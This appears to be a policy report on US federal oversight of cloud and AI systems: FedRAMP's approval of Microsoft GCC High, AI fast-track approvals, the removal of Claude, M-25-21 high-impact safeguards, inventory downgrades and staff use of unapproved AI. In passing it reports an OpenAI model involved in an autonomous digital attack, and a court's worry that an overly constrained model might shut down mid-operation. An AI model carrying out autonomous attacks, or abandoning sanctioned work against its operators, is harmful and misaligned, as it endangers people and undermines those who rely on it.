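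Few of the reasons agencies gave sound like deliberate evasion. Officials at two agencies could not find an approved provider that met their needs. An official at another said compliance was expensive and providers would not pay for it without enough federal demand. This leaves both sides stuck, because an agency cannot properly become a customer until the provider has gone through the process. One agency had issued its own authorisation because FedRAMP was taking so long, and another believed its services were private clouds, which can be exempt.

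OMB could not have known how widely agencies used unapproved services, because it collected data only on their use of approved ones. GAO told it to start monitoring. Over four years later, GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that OMB had still not fully done so, and that nine agencies were using unapproved services. The number of approvals had grown by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. The fall from 15 agencies to nine is encouraging, but an agency with one unapproved service counts the same as an agency with 90, so the number of unapproved services could have risen or fallen.

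The purchasing rules leave some room for the same problem. In July 2026 Veterans Affairs clarified that a vendor can win a contract without an existing FedRAMP certification (Edwards (2026), in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This helps new providers that are not yet certified, but it also lets the department commit to a supplier before the security review is finished.

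### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's office software, including email and Teams, for sensitive government data. The Justice Department reviewed it, approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP received the security package that April. Agencies could use the service during FedRAMP's review, and FedRAMP's public marketplace listed it as "in process".

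In 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed what happened next from internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moved between Microsoft's servers and where it was encrypted on the way. Microsoft called the request too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service alone. Some months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted. Team members recalled that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

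By October 2023, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told the company to start again if it still wanted approval.

The outside assessors had not settled the matter either. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required. Coalfire declined to comment. Microsoft was paying both firms, as FedRAMP's rules require, and FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to privately share any criticism they were unwilling to put in their reports. This suggests that FedRAMP already accepted that the official reports might be too lenient.

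At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, who had approved GCC High in 2020, sided with Microsoft. Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and denies that the hire was connected to her decisions.

In 2024 a new FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. It got through two of the many services in the package, email and Teams, and found basic problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them promptly. One member called the package "a pile of shit", and the team's summary recorded "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

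FedRAMP approved GCC High on 26 December 2024. According to the team's summary, a refusal would have affected several agencies that were already using it. The Justice and Energy departments depended on the service by then. So did defence contractors such as Boeing, because the Pentagon required contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards and Microsoft had marketed GCC High as meeting them. FedRAMP attached conditions to the approval and a cover report warning agencies that the service carried unknown risks.

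Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible, never received the feedback in the 2024 summary and has met the conditions. Bergin told ProPublica that the diagrams had no standard, so something was always missing, and he compared the requests to a "rock fetching exercise". This is a fair complaint about a badly specified requirement, although FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template. GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but it defended the programme and pointed to reforms since 2020.

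### Why withholding approval did not work

FedRAMP withheld approval for more than three years while it waited for evidence, which is the remedy in Aghion and Tirole's footnote. But Microsoft could sell GCC High in the meantime, so it had much less reason to produce the diagrams, and each new customer made a refusal more disruptive.

The decision has a reasonable defence. The Justice Department would probably have gone on using GCC High without FedRAMP's approval, and a conditional approval at least gave FedRAMP some leverage over Microsoft. Justice officials also thought the cloud was better than the old government data centres. Missing diagrams do not prove that a system is insecure. Approval does not prove that a system is safe either, since in 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the cheaper version, GCC, which FedRAMP had authorised.

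But this defence works only because the rules had let the service spread. If FedRAMP had limited GCC High to the Justice Department during the review and set an expiry date for that permission, it could have refused approval with much less disruption.

Someone must also enforce the conditions. FedRAMP now has about two dozen staff and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. In 2025 Justice officials learned from ProPublica's reporting, not from FedRAMP, that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the department's sensitive cloud systems, although the department bans non-citizens from such work. Microsoft acknowledges that its written security plan didn't mention this, but maintains that it told Justice officials before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

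### The 2025 overhaul and the fast track for AI

In 2025 FedRAMP announced a new process called 20x. Providers show that they meet measurable "Key Security Indicators" instead of describing their controls in long documents, and they no longer need an agency sponsor.

FedRAMP also changed what its approval means. In 2024 a White House memo called for an expert programme that could validate providers' security claims. FedRAMP (2025) instead described a final review that checks whether agencies have the information they need, without trying to eliminate all risk. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Agencies now make that judgment, but they often lack the staff for a thorough review. Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp.

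The fast track for AI began in August 2025. Under the criteria published by FedRAMP (2025), it covers conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. The provider must:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and role-based access
- keep each customer's data separate
- be on GSA's main purchasing schedule
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
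- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of these criteria covers how the model behaves. That is reasonable for a security programme, but an official who sees a chatbot on the marketplace could easily assume that someone has checked its answers.

The demand rule improves on what happened with GCC High, whose popularity became a reason to approve it late. Under the rule, popularity counts in favor of reviewing a service early, so the services most likely to spread get reviewed before they have spread very far.

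OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list. It was originally due to receive low-level approval by early November 2025, and GSA's *AI in action* (2025) gave January 2026 as the expected date for the first three AI approvals at that level. OpenAI (2026) announced a moderate-level approval on 27 April, a little over eight months after the fast track opened. GCC High's approval took four years and eight months, though it was at the more demanding high level.

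FedRAMP finalised its rules for 20x in June 2026 and replaced the old levels with classes. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity was the first to reach Class C under the final rules. OpenAI and Google hold certifications from the pilot phase, and nearly 100 products have begun the process, including some from Anthropic. FedRAMP believes agencies already use the pilot products widely, but it lacks the data to show this and still cannot calculate its own coverage.

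### AI that arrives inside an approved product

After FedRAMP approves a service, the provider can change it. Microsoft has added its Copilot assistant to office software that agencies were already using. The 2025 federal inventory of AI uses lists 102 that run on some version of Copilot, more than on any other supplier's product (Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*).

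A new model can also reach agencies through a service that is already approved. In August, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already approved. Weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. It is unclear whether FedRAMP reviewed the models before agencies got them. The published fast-track criteria do not require a new review when a provider changes the model.

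Even a full security review might have found nothing new, because the log-ins, encryption and data storage can stay the same while the model behind them becomes able to do far more, including harm. An approval process meant to catch such changes would need to treat a new model as a new product, or at least run a fixed set of behavioural tests whenever the model changes.

AI features that cost nothing extra also avoid controls that apply only when an agency spends money. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares today's AI offers to the free security upgrades that technology companies gave the government after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s, and warns that free offers have a cost later.

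Agencies also swap models themselves. In March 2026, following an order from the president, the State Department replaced the model behind its internal chatbot, StateChat, within days. Staff kept the same tool, but any tests of its accuracy on the old model no longer applied.

### How quickly agencies dropped Claude

Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon had six months to do so because Claude was embedded in military platforms.

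The order tested whether the centre could make agencies drop a supplier, and no agency had to check whether any system was safe. The civilian agencies responded very fast. GSA removed Anthropic from its AI platform and purchasing schedule the same day. By the following Monday, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026), State had moved StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency was ending all use of Anthropic products. State gave staff who had built their own assistants on Claude until 6 March to switch, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The Treasury, NASA and the government's personnel office also stopped using Anthropic's products or planned to.

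The Pentagon was slower to move off Claude. Its removal order of 6 March set a 180-day limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. That limit would have expired on 2 September, but on 11 September the department was still preparing to move its last classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

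Compliance was also incomplete elsewhere, and the courts soon interrupted it. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, paused the order, and GSA (2026) restored Anthropic's products. On 27 August she ruled that the government-wide ban was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and that the company had not received the notice it was due. She rejected the claims against some agencies because they had taken no action on the ban or only temporary action, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She also noted that the government was discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which was inconsistent with treating the company as a saboteur.

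In a separate case under a different law, however, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. The court found it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic was considering an appeal to the full court.

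The government took days to remove a chatbot's model from several agencies, but FedRAMP felt unable to refuse GCC High after almost five years. Part of the reason is that replacing the model behind a chat window is much easier than replacing a department's email, as the Pentagon found when it had to take Claude out of military systems. Agencies could also follow the order just by recognising a supplier's name. A safety standard would require them to find out which of their systems fail, and those may come from any supplier.

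Lin's objections concerned retaliation, notice and procedure. A gatekeeper that warned a supplier and then removed its system for failing published tests would probably have a much stronger legal position.

### The DOGE audit

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, placed teams inside agencies in 2025 and made early cuts to FedRAMP's staff and budget. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO tried to find out what access six of those teams had to agency systems, and whether the agencies had applied their usual security controls.

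GAO learned little from its audit of DOGE's data practices. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four agencies, including finance, personnel and contract systems, but that GAO could not determine how extensive the access was. Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration did not respond to GAO's requests for information. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration disputed GAO's authority to conduct an audit requested by a committee's senior minority member. The Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave partial answers, citing litigation or the nature of the information.

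Of the responses FedScoop describes, the consumer bureau's was the most detailed. It confirmed various levels of access to eight systems and supplied records showing that six DOGE members had received a privacy briefing and four had finished security training. It also complained that GAO's requests placed an undue burden on it.

This doesn't prove that DOGE broke security rules, since the agencies may have applied every control and refused to show it. But GAO notes that the law entitles it to the records, and that it has routinely obtained the same kind of information from these and other agencies in past cybersecurity audits. The agencies did not cooperate as usual when the audit covered a team with the president's backing.

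GAO also had to ask for information after the teams already had access. If agencies had to record each user's name, system and level of access in a central log before opening an account, an auditor would not depend on the agencies' later cooperation. Someone would still have to stop a powerful team from getting unlogged accounts.

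## The US rule that high-impact AI must meet minimum safeguards or stop

FedRAMP's reviewers check whether cloud services are secure, while a separate federal rule covers what agencies do with AI. That rule required agencies to put minimum safeguards around high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. It covers nearly all of the executive branch, but each agency decides which of its systems count as high-impact.

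### What the memorandum requires

OMB Director Russell Vought set out the rule for the heads of all agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum also known by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on people's rights, health or safety, on their access to jobs, housing, credit or government services, or on critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets.

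The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk of visa applicants, detecting fraud against government services and screening job applicants. An official who decides that one of these uses does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time. Agencies must publish a summary of each such decision, but OMB receives the full explanation only if it asks.

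The presumption covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for decisions in the 15 areas, but whether AI meets that test is often disputed. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in one of these areas without being a principal basis for the result. The memorandum doesn't explain how heavily an official must rely on AI before it becomes a principal basis.

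A high-impact use needs seven safeguards:

- testing before launch that reflects real conditions, if necessary by querying a supplier's model from outside
- a written impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review, and which an official must sign to accept the risk
- monitoring after launch, including for changes in the system or its use
- training for the staff who operate it
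- human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- a timely human review and a chance to appeal for people it affects, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

A pilot is exempt from the minimum safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system, but must explain in writing why applying it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year.

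Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. It also excludes software that only follows human-written rules, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging.

OMB sets the standard and collects reports, but any approval of individual systems happens within the agencies. In its memorandum, OMB asks agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose officials who are responsible for the results the AI is supposed to deliver. This keeps decisions close to the people who understand the work, but those people also have the most to gain from a lenient decision. Agencies' chief AI officers also have to promote the use of AI as well as police it. The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline and gives members of the public no right to enforce its requirements.

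Much of this rule came from M-24-10, the Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum, which used the labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" and also ordered agencies to stop using systems that fell short. Accounts differ on how much the test for which systems are covered has changed. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that both the old and new definitions depend on whether AI is "a principal basis" for a decision. But *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the 2024 test as whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. That wording is broader, because AI can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. If agencies used it in 2024, some systems could have left the category later without any change in how staff used them.

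Agencies therefore had two years to prepare by April 2026, and many had started. In *AI in Action*, Clare Martorana (2025), then federal chief information officer, reported that by mid-December 2024 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of their rights- or safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%.

### What the 2025 inventory shows

Agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required them to include planned uses, pilots and recently retired uses. They could report 20 common uses in bulk, such as summarising long reports or writing first drafts, unless a particular one was high-impact. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to report. Agencies had to answer the questions about safeguards only for high-impact uses that they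 reported as fully deployed under "stage of development".

Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory (12.3%) as high-impact. The comparable share in 2024 was 16.5% (351 of 2,133). Agencies put another 110 of the 2025 uses in a new category, for uses that are "presumed high-impact" but that the agency judged not to be. Counting those as high-impact would raise the 2025 share to 15.4%.

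A change in NASA's reporting explains a little over a third of the fall in the high-impact share. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's reported AI uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began reporting research projects it had previously left out, and it classed only one as high-impact. Without NASA, the high-impact share fell from 16.6% to 13.9%.

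Some sources report that federal AI use grew by 70% in 2025 and others by 105%, because they compare the same 2025 total with different 2024 counts. Government Executive used an early 2024 count of 1,757, which gives 105%. After late entries, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had reached 2,133 by 23 January 2025, which gives 69%. The lower figure is the fairer comparison because both of its totals include late entries. Without NASA it would be about 51%, and some of the growth may be old uses that agencies listed for the first time.

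The agencies classified their uses very differently. The 2025 counts in this table come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates OMB's file, and the 2024 counts come from OMB's summary.

| Department | Rights- or safety-impacting, 2024 | High-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 (1.5%) | 2 of 447 (0.4%) |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 (19%) | 55 of 238 (23%) |
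| Justice | 124 of 240 (52%) | 114 of 314 (36%) |
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 (63%) | 215 of 367 (59%) |

Some variation is natural, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and the Justice Department investigates crimes. It is harder to explain why Health and Human Services reported only two high-impact uses, because the definition of high-impact includes health and safety. The department had not yet deployed either one, so by its own account it had no system that needed the safeguards.

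One system that left the category is a tool from the data company Palantir. The department uses it to extract information about parents from notices on children whom border officials have separated from their families. The department classed the tool as safety-impacting in 2024, but in 2025 it judged that the tool was "narrowly focused" on extracting data and was not a principal basis for any decision. This judgment is reasonable if staff check the notices themselves. If they rely on the extracted data, a missed detail could delay the search for a child's parent.

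Another 2024 entry described AI that would recommend how staff should prioritize reports about the safety of released children. A very similar 2025 entry described extracting data from the reports and checking that they were complete, but did not mention prioritizing them. The department may have narrowed the tool or only its description. It did not answer FedScoop's questions.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across government by agency and name in both years' inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of these downgrades by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained a label. Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information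 about safeguards.

### The deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April. Veterans Affairs, which had the most work to do, filled in all nine safeguard answers for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including AI that helps review colonoscopy and breast exam results. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, so they no longer had to comply.

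The Labor Department reported that it had put every safeguard in place and had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The previous inventory gave no risk levels, so outsiders cannot tell which risky uses the department stopped, if any.

NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the agency was still developing the monitoring and had not finished the independent review. A State Department spokesperson said the department had not decommissioned any AI, although its April inventory listed a high-impact use, which had been a pilot earlier in the year, as retired.

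The Environmental Protection Agency decided that an AI records management system was no longer high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same for its two deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Energy Department did not respond to FedScoop, but there is a good case for its decision. An office assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and the original label may have been too cautious. But staff can also ask the same assistant to compare job applicants, and a single entry for the whole product can't show whether they do.

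The Energy Department also had one of the few waivers FedScoop found. It waived independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department listed the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. Waivers were probably rare because agencies had easier options. A waiver requires a written risk assessment from the chief AI officer personally, a report to OMB and a new certification every year. The requirements are lighter for a use that an agency calls a pilot or judges not to be high-impact.

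The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updates. The first three accounted for 171 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%, though some of those were pilots or not yet in use. The lack of updates does not prove that the departments lacked safeguards. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

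### Homeland Security's July revision

Homeland Security published its revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. It generally filled in the safeguard answers for its high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with the one from January and found changes that went in several directions:

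| Tool | Change between January and July | Department's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection's mobile identity tool for travellers | From high-impact to presumed high-impact but judged not; safeguard answers deleted | None |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) licence plate tool | Back to pilot; safeguard answers deleted | None |
| Visa applicant database with facial recognition | From high-impact to presumed high-impact but judged not | It is a search function and not a principal basis for any decision |
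| Airport security "Answer Engine" | Up to high-impact; safeguard answers added | None |
| "AskTSA", which helps staff handle travellers' questions | Whole entry deleted, though in use since December 2024 | None |

Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, was most troubled by the travellers' identity tool. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it," he told FedScoop. But the form's safeguard questions apply only to high-impact uses, so an official who changed the label may simply have cleared the fields that no longer applied. Staff may still be testing and monitoring the tool as before, but the public can no longer see whether they are, and the department did not give the reason that would justify the change.

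ICE had been operating the licence plate tool since September 2025, and its answers about the safeguards were all "in-progress". A high-impact tool with unfinished safeguards should have stopped on 3 April. By calling the tool a pilot, ICE avoided a breach without finishing the safeguards. The pilot exemption requires a limited scale and duration and a certificate from the chief AI officer, and FedScoop's account does not show whether ICE met those conditions. Drivers can hardly opt out of a camera that reads their number plates, but the memorandum requires an opt-out only "when possible".

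ICE disclosed that it had been using a real-time AI translation tool since June 2025. The January inventory had listed the tool, which officers use in immigration interviews, as not yet deployed. Bowman praised the new entry for naming the supplier, the risks and the safeguards, but pointed out that the tool had been running for a year before the public inventory showed it was in use.

The department also retired four uses. One was ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people awaiting immigration decisions from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Another was an ICE tool for screening résumés, only a few months old. The other two were a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water and a code-writing tool.

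### When is AI the basis for a hiring decision?

In August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, published its own interpretation of "principal basis". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) advises agencies that four common uses are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing completed hiring in aggregate. The memo, which OPM director Scott Kupor wrote in consultation with OMB, does not bind agencies.

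Screening job applicants is one of the 15 presumed categories, so Kupor needed an argument for the second use. He accepts that a human reviewer does not by itself take AI outside the definition, but he thinks the source of the justification for the decision matters. Suppose AI summarises an applicant's record with references to the original documents. If the official reads the whole file, judges it against the requirements and would have reached the same result without the summary, the justification comes from the record rather than the AI. An official who merely approves the AI's output is relying on it as a principal basis, regardless of the written procedure, and the agency must apply the safeguards.

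The same reasoning applies to AI that scores and ranks candidates, if an official can trace every score to the applicant's own answers. Kupor still holds agencies to several other duties, such as checking that AI applies veterans' preference correctly and keeping every hiring action open to audit.

In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, the office's chief information officer, explains why it thought the guidance necessary. He argues that an HR employee who tries AI risks being accused of misuse while other people benefit from the faster hiring, so without a clear policy many do nothing. Hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr writes that agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, which he calls "overly cautious".

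Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop, in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), that clear guidance was generally a positive step. But he objected that agencies may now use tools that summarize or recommend candidates without the safeguards, even though their output will plainly affect who gets the job. High-impact status does not ban a tool, as Kupor also points out, and only requires the agency to test and monitor it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, had already proposed the simpler test of whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

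Kupor's test is sound in principle, and it rules out the argument that a human signature is enough. Its weakness is that it depends on what officials do in practice. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and reading each file properly takes 15 minutes, or 100 hours in all. If AI summaries cut this to three minutes per file, the work takes 20 hours, but the official has only those three minutes to read the summary, check the file and form an independent view. Some of the saving is legitimate, because checking a line the AI has found is faster than searching for it. But a quick check of the highlighted lines will not reveal a qualification that the AI missed.

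An agency could measure how much its officials rely on the AI by having them judge a random sample of files without the summaries, or by putting a few deliberate errors into summaries and counting how many the officials notice. Kupor calls for sampling to establish accuracy, especially before an official rejects someone. But the agency has to decide how much its officials rely on the AI before it knows whether the safeguards require testing, and testing is the best way to measure that reliance.

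Friedler's test is much easier to apply, but it would cover far more tools. Even a tool that alphabetizes applications is part of the decision process, and if every such tool needed an impact assessment and an independent review, reviewers would have less time for the dangerous tools. A workable rule might use her test for the 15 presumed categories and Kupor's for everything else.

### Systems missing from the list

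An agency can leave a system unclassified by omitting it from its inventory. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)). The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. Managers disagreed, although they accepted that the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

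The managers had a weak case for leaving it out. Detecting fraud against government services is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so an official who disagreed with the label should have explained why in writing. OMB's instructions also required agencies to list pilots. The managers could justify a lower rating by arguing that a flag only starts an investigation, but that wouldn't justify omitting the entry.

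The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. It did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on small business programmes, found that staff could not explain why the agency had not published earlier ones. The agency had paused its AI in March 2025 except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, so any new risk was most likely to be in a pilot. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

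The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, tried harder but still missed systems. Its internal inventory grew from 10 AI uses in 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Another GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), found that the IRS had left out the AI that its contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometrics. Officials had not known that ID.me was using AI. The inventory also lacked several tools that the criminal investigation unit used to gather online information for building cases.

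GAO attributed the gaps mostly to confusion. Staff in charge of the missing systems knew about the AI rules but did not realise they applied to AI bought under contract. Criminal investigators found the 2024 instructions on commercial tools unclear and were wary of revealing their methods to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven more uses to the inventory. Procurement officials had tried some keyword searches, but in May 2025 they had no plans to review all the agency's existing contracts, even though the IRS had bought contract software with an AI search function and listed it in the inventory.

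The existing entries were also often unreliable. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of them. Nearly 10% of uses lacked a status or a stage of development, which an agency needs to determine whether the safeguards apply. One entry covered three uses of the same AI. The IRS had built it to select tax returns for research audits, then extended it to enforcement audits in two other units. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could judge whether each use was high-impact. The IRS disagreed, arguing that all three had similar goals.

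The gaps grew during a period of weaker central control. In March 2025 the IRS suspended the central reviews it had introduced the year before, citing changes in federal guidance, and left oversight to each business unit. It also lost staff and stopped checking the quality of inventory entries because the AI governance team had become too small. In February 2026 it brought back expert review for high-impact uses. The experts can review only uses that the units declare, so the IRS will have to get better at finding AI in its contracts.

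### Did the rule stop anything?

The US inventory discloses about 3,600 uses of AI, far more than Britain or Australia has published. Outsiders can also compare its versions. FedScoop could spot the deleted safeguard answers because the January file still existed, and Brookings could count the downgrades because agencies had also filed in 2024.

It is harder to tell whether the rule made agencies abandon dangerous systems, because a retirement near the deadline may have had another cause. Homeland Security did not explain why it dropped the Hurricane Score, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not helped. The tool had also stayed in use throughout the period of the 2024 memorandum. Agencies often retire AI tools, and about 9% of the entries in the 2025 inventory were already retired. At that rate, Homeland Security, with 238 entries, would retire about ten in six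 months, but it retired only four.

The mix of those four retirements is more suggestive. Three were high-impact, although only 23% of the department's uses were. If the label made no difference to which tools the department dropped, the chance of three or more out of four would be about 4%. Four retirements are too few to be conclusive, and high-impact tools also attract more criticism, which may have made them harder to keep. The department dropped the résumé tool, for example, while ICE was under scrutiny for its rapid hiring.

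Agencies do not have to say on the form why they retired a use, which makes the question hard to answer. Requiring a reason would at least separate tools that failed their tests from tools that nobody wanted. The list would also be more trustworthy if agencies kept the old safeguard answers when they downgraded a system, and recorded the date and reason for the change. Giving every pilot an end date would help too, because anyone could then see when its exemption had run out.

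OMB could also use its existing power to ask for the written explanation behind each of the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then judged not to be. At an hour each, one person could read them all in under three weeks. Some of the decisions would be sensible corrections, as the Energy Department's Copilot entries may have been. The explanations would not show how far staff rely on the AI in practice, but asking for them would identify the agencies that had written none.

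## Staff use of unapproved AI tools in firms and public bodies

An inventory can list only the systems that somebody declares. Staff have little reason to declare a chatbot they open in a browser tab, and many would not think of it as a system. A free account has a whole-life cost of zero, so it falls below any spending threshold.

### How firms approve a tool, and how staff avoid asking

In a typical firm, an employee who wants a new AI tool fills in a request that names the tool, the task and the data involved. Security staff check where the supplier stores data and who can log in. Lawyers read the terms, especially any on whether the supplier may train its models on what customers type. A data protection officer decides what information staff may enter. If everyone agrees, the tool joins an approved list, often with limits such as a ban on entering customer records. Approval can take weeks,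 but an employee can open a personal account in about a minute.

A personal account is the simplest way round the approval process. A browser extension can be riskier because it may be able to read any page the employee has open, including internal systems. A free trial produces no invoice for the finance team to question. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, also lists AI features embedded in platforms the company already uses, which is how Copilot reached US agencies.

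Suppliers often switch on AI features by default. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that carry out tasks on their own between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, they became available in companies' ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces on 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out. *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (Redmond, 2026) reported that a planned Microsoft setting allowing ordinary users to create "agent blueprints", which are templates for AI agents, would be on by default. An administrator who misses such an announcement therefore allows the feature without having decided to.

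### What workers admit

The University of Melbourne led a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and published it with KPMG (2025). Fieldwork began in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), and the study included more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). KPMG sells consulting advice on this subject, but the sample is large and the questions are fairly clear.

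The researchers asked workers who use AI how they get access to it. Free public tools were the most common answer (70%), followed by tools from the employer (42%) and public tools that the worker pays for (18%). Workers could choose more than one answer. The researchers also asked how often they had done certain things at work:

| What the worker had done | Rarely | Sometimes or more often | Ever |
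|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that break policies or guidelines | 13% | 31% | 44% |
| Put company information into a public AI tool | 14% | 34% | 48% |
| Used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | 18% | 38% | 56% |
| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 19% | 42% | 61% |

These percentages are based only on employees who use AI. If the questions went to everyone who ever uses it at work (73% of employees), just under a third of all employees admitted breaking a rule.

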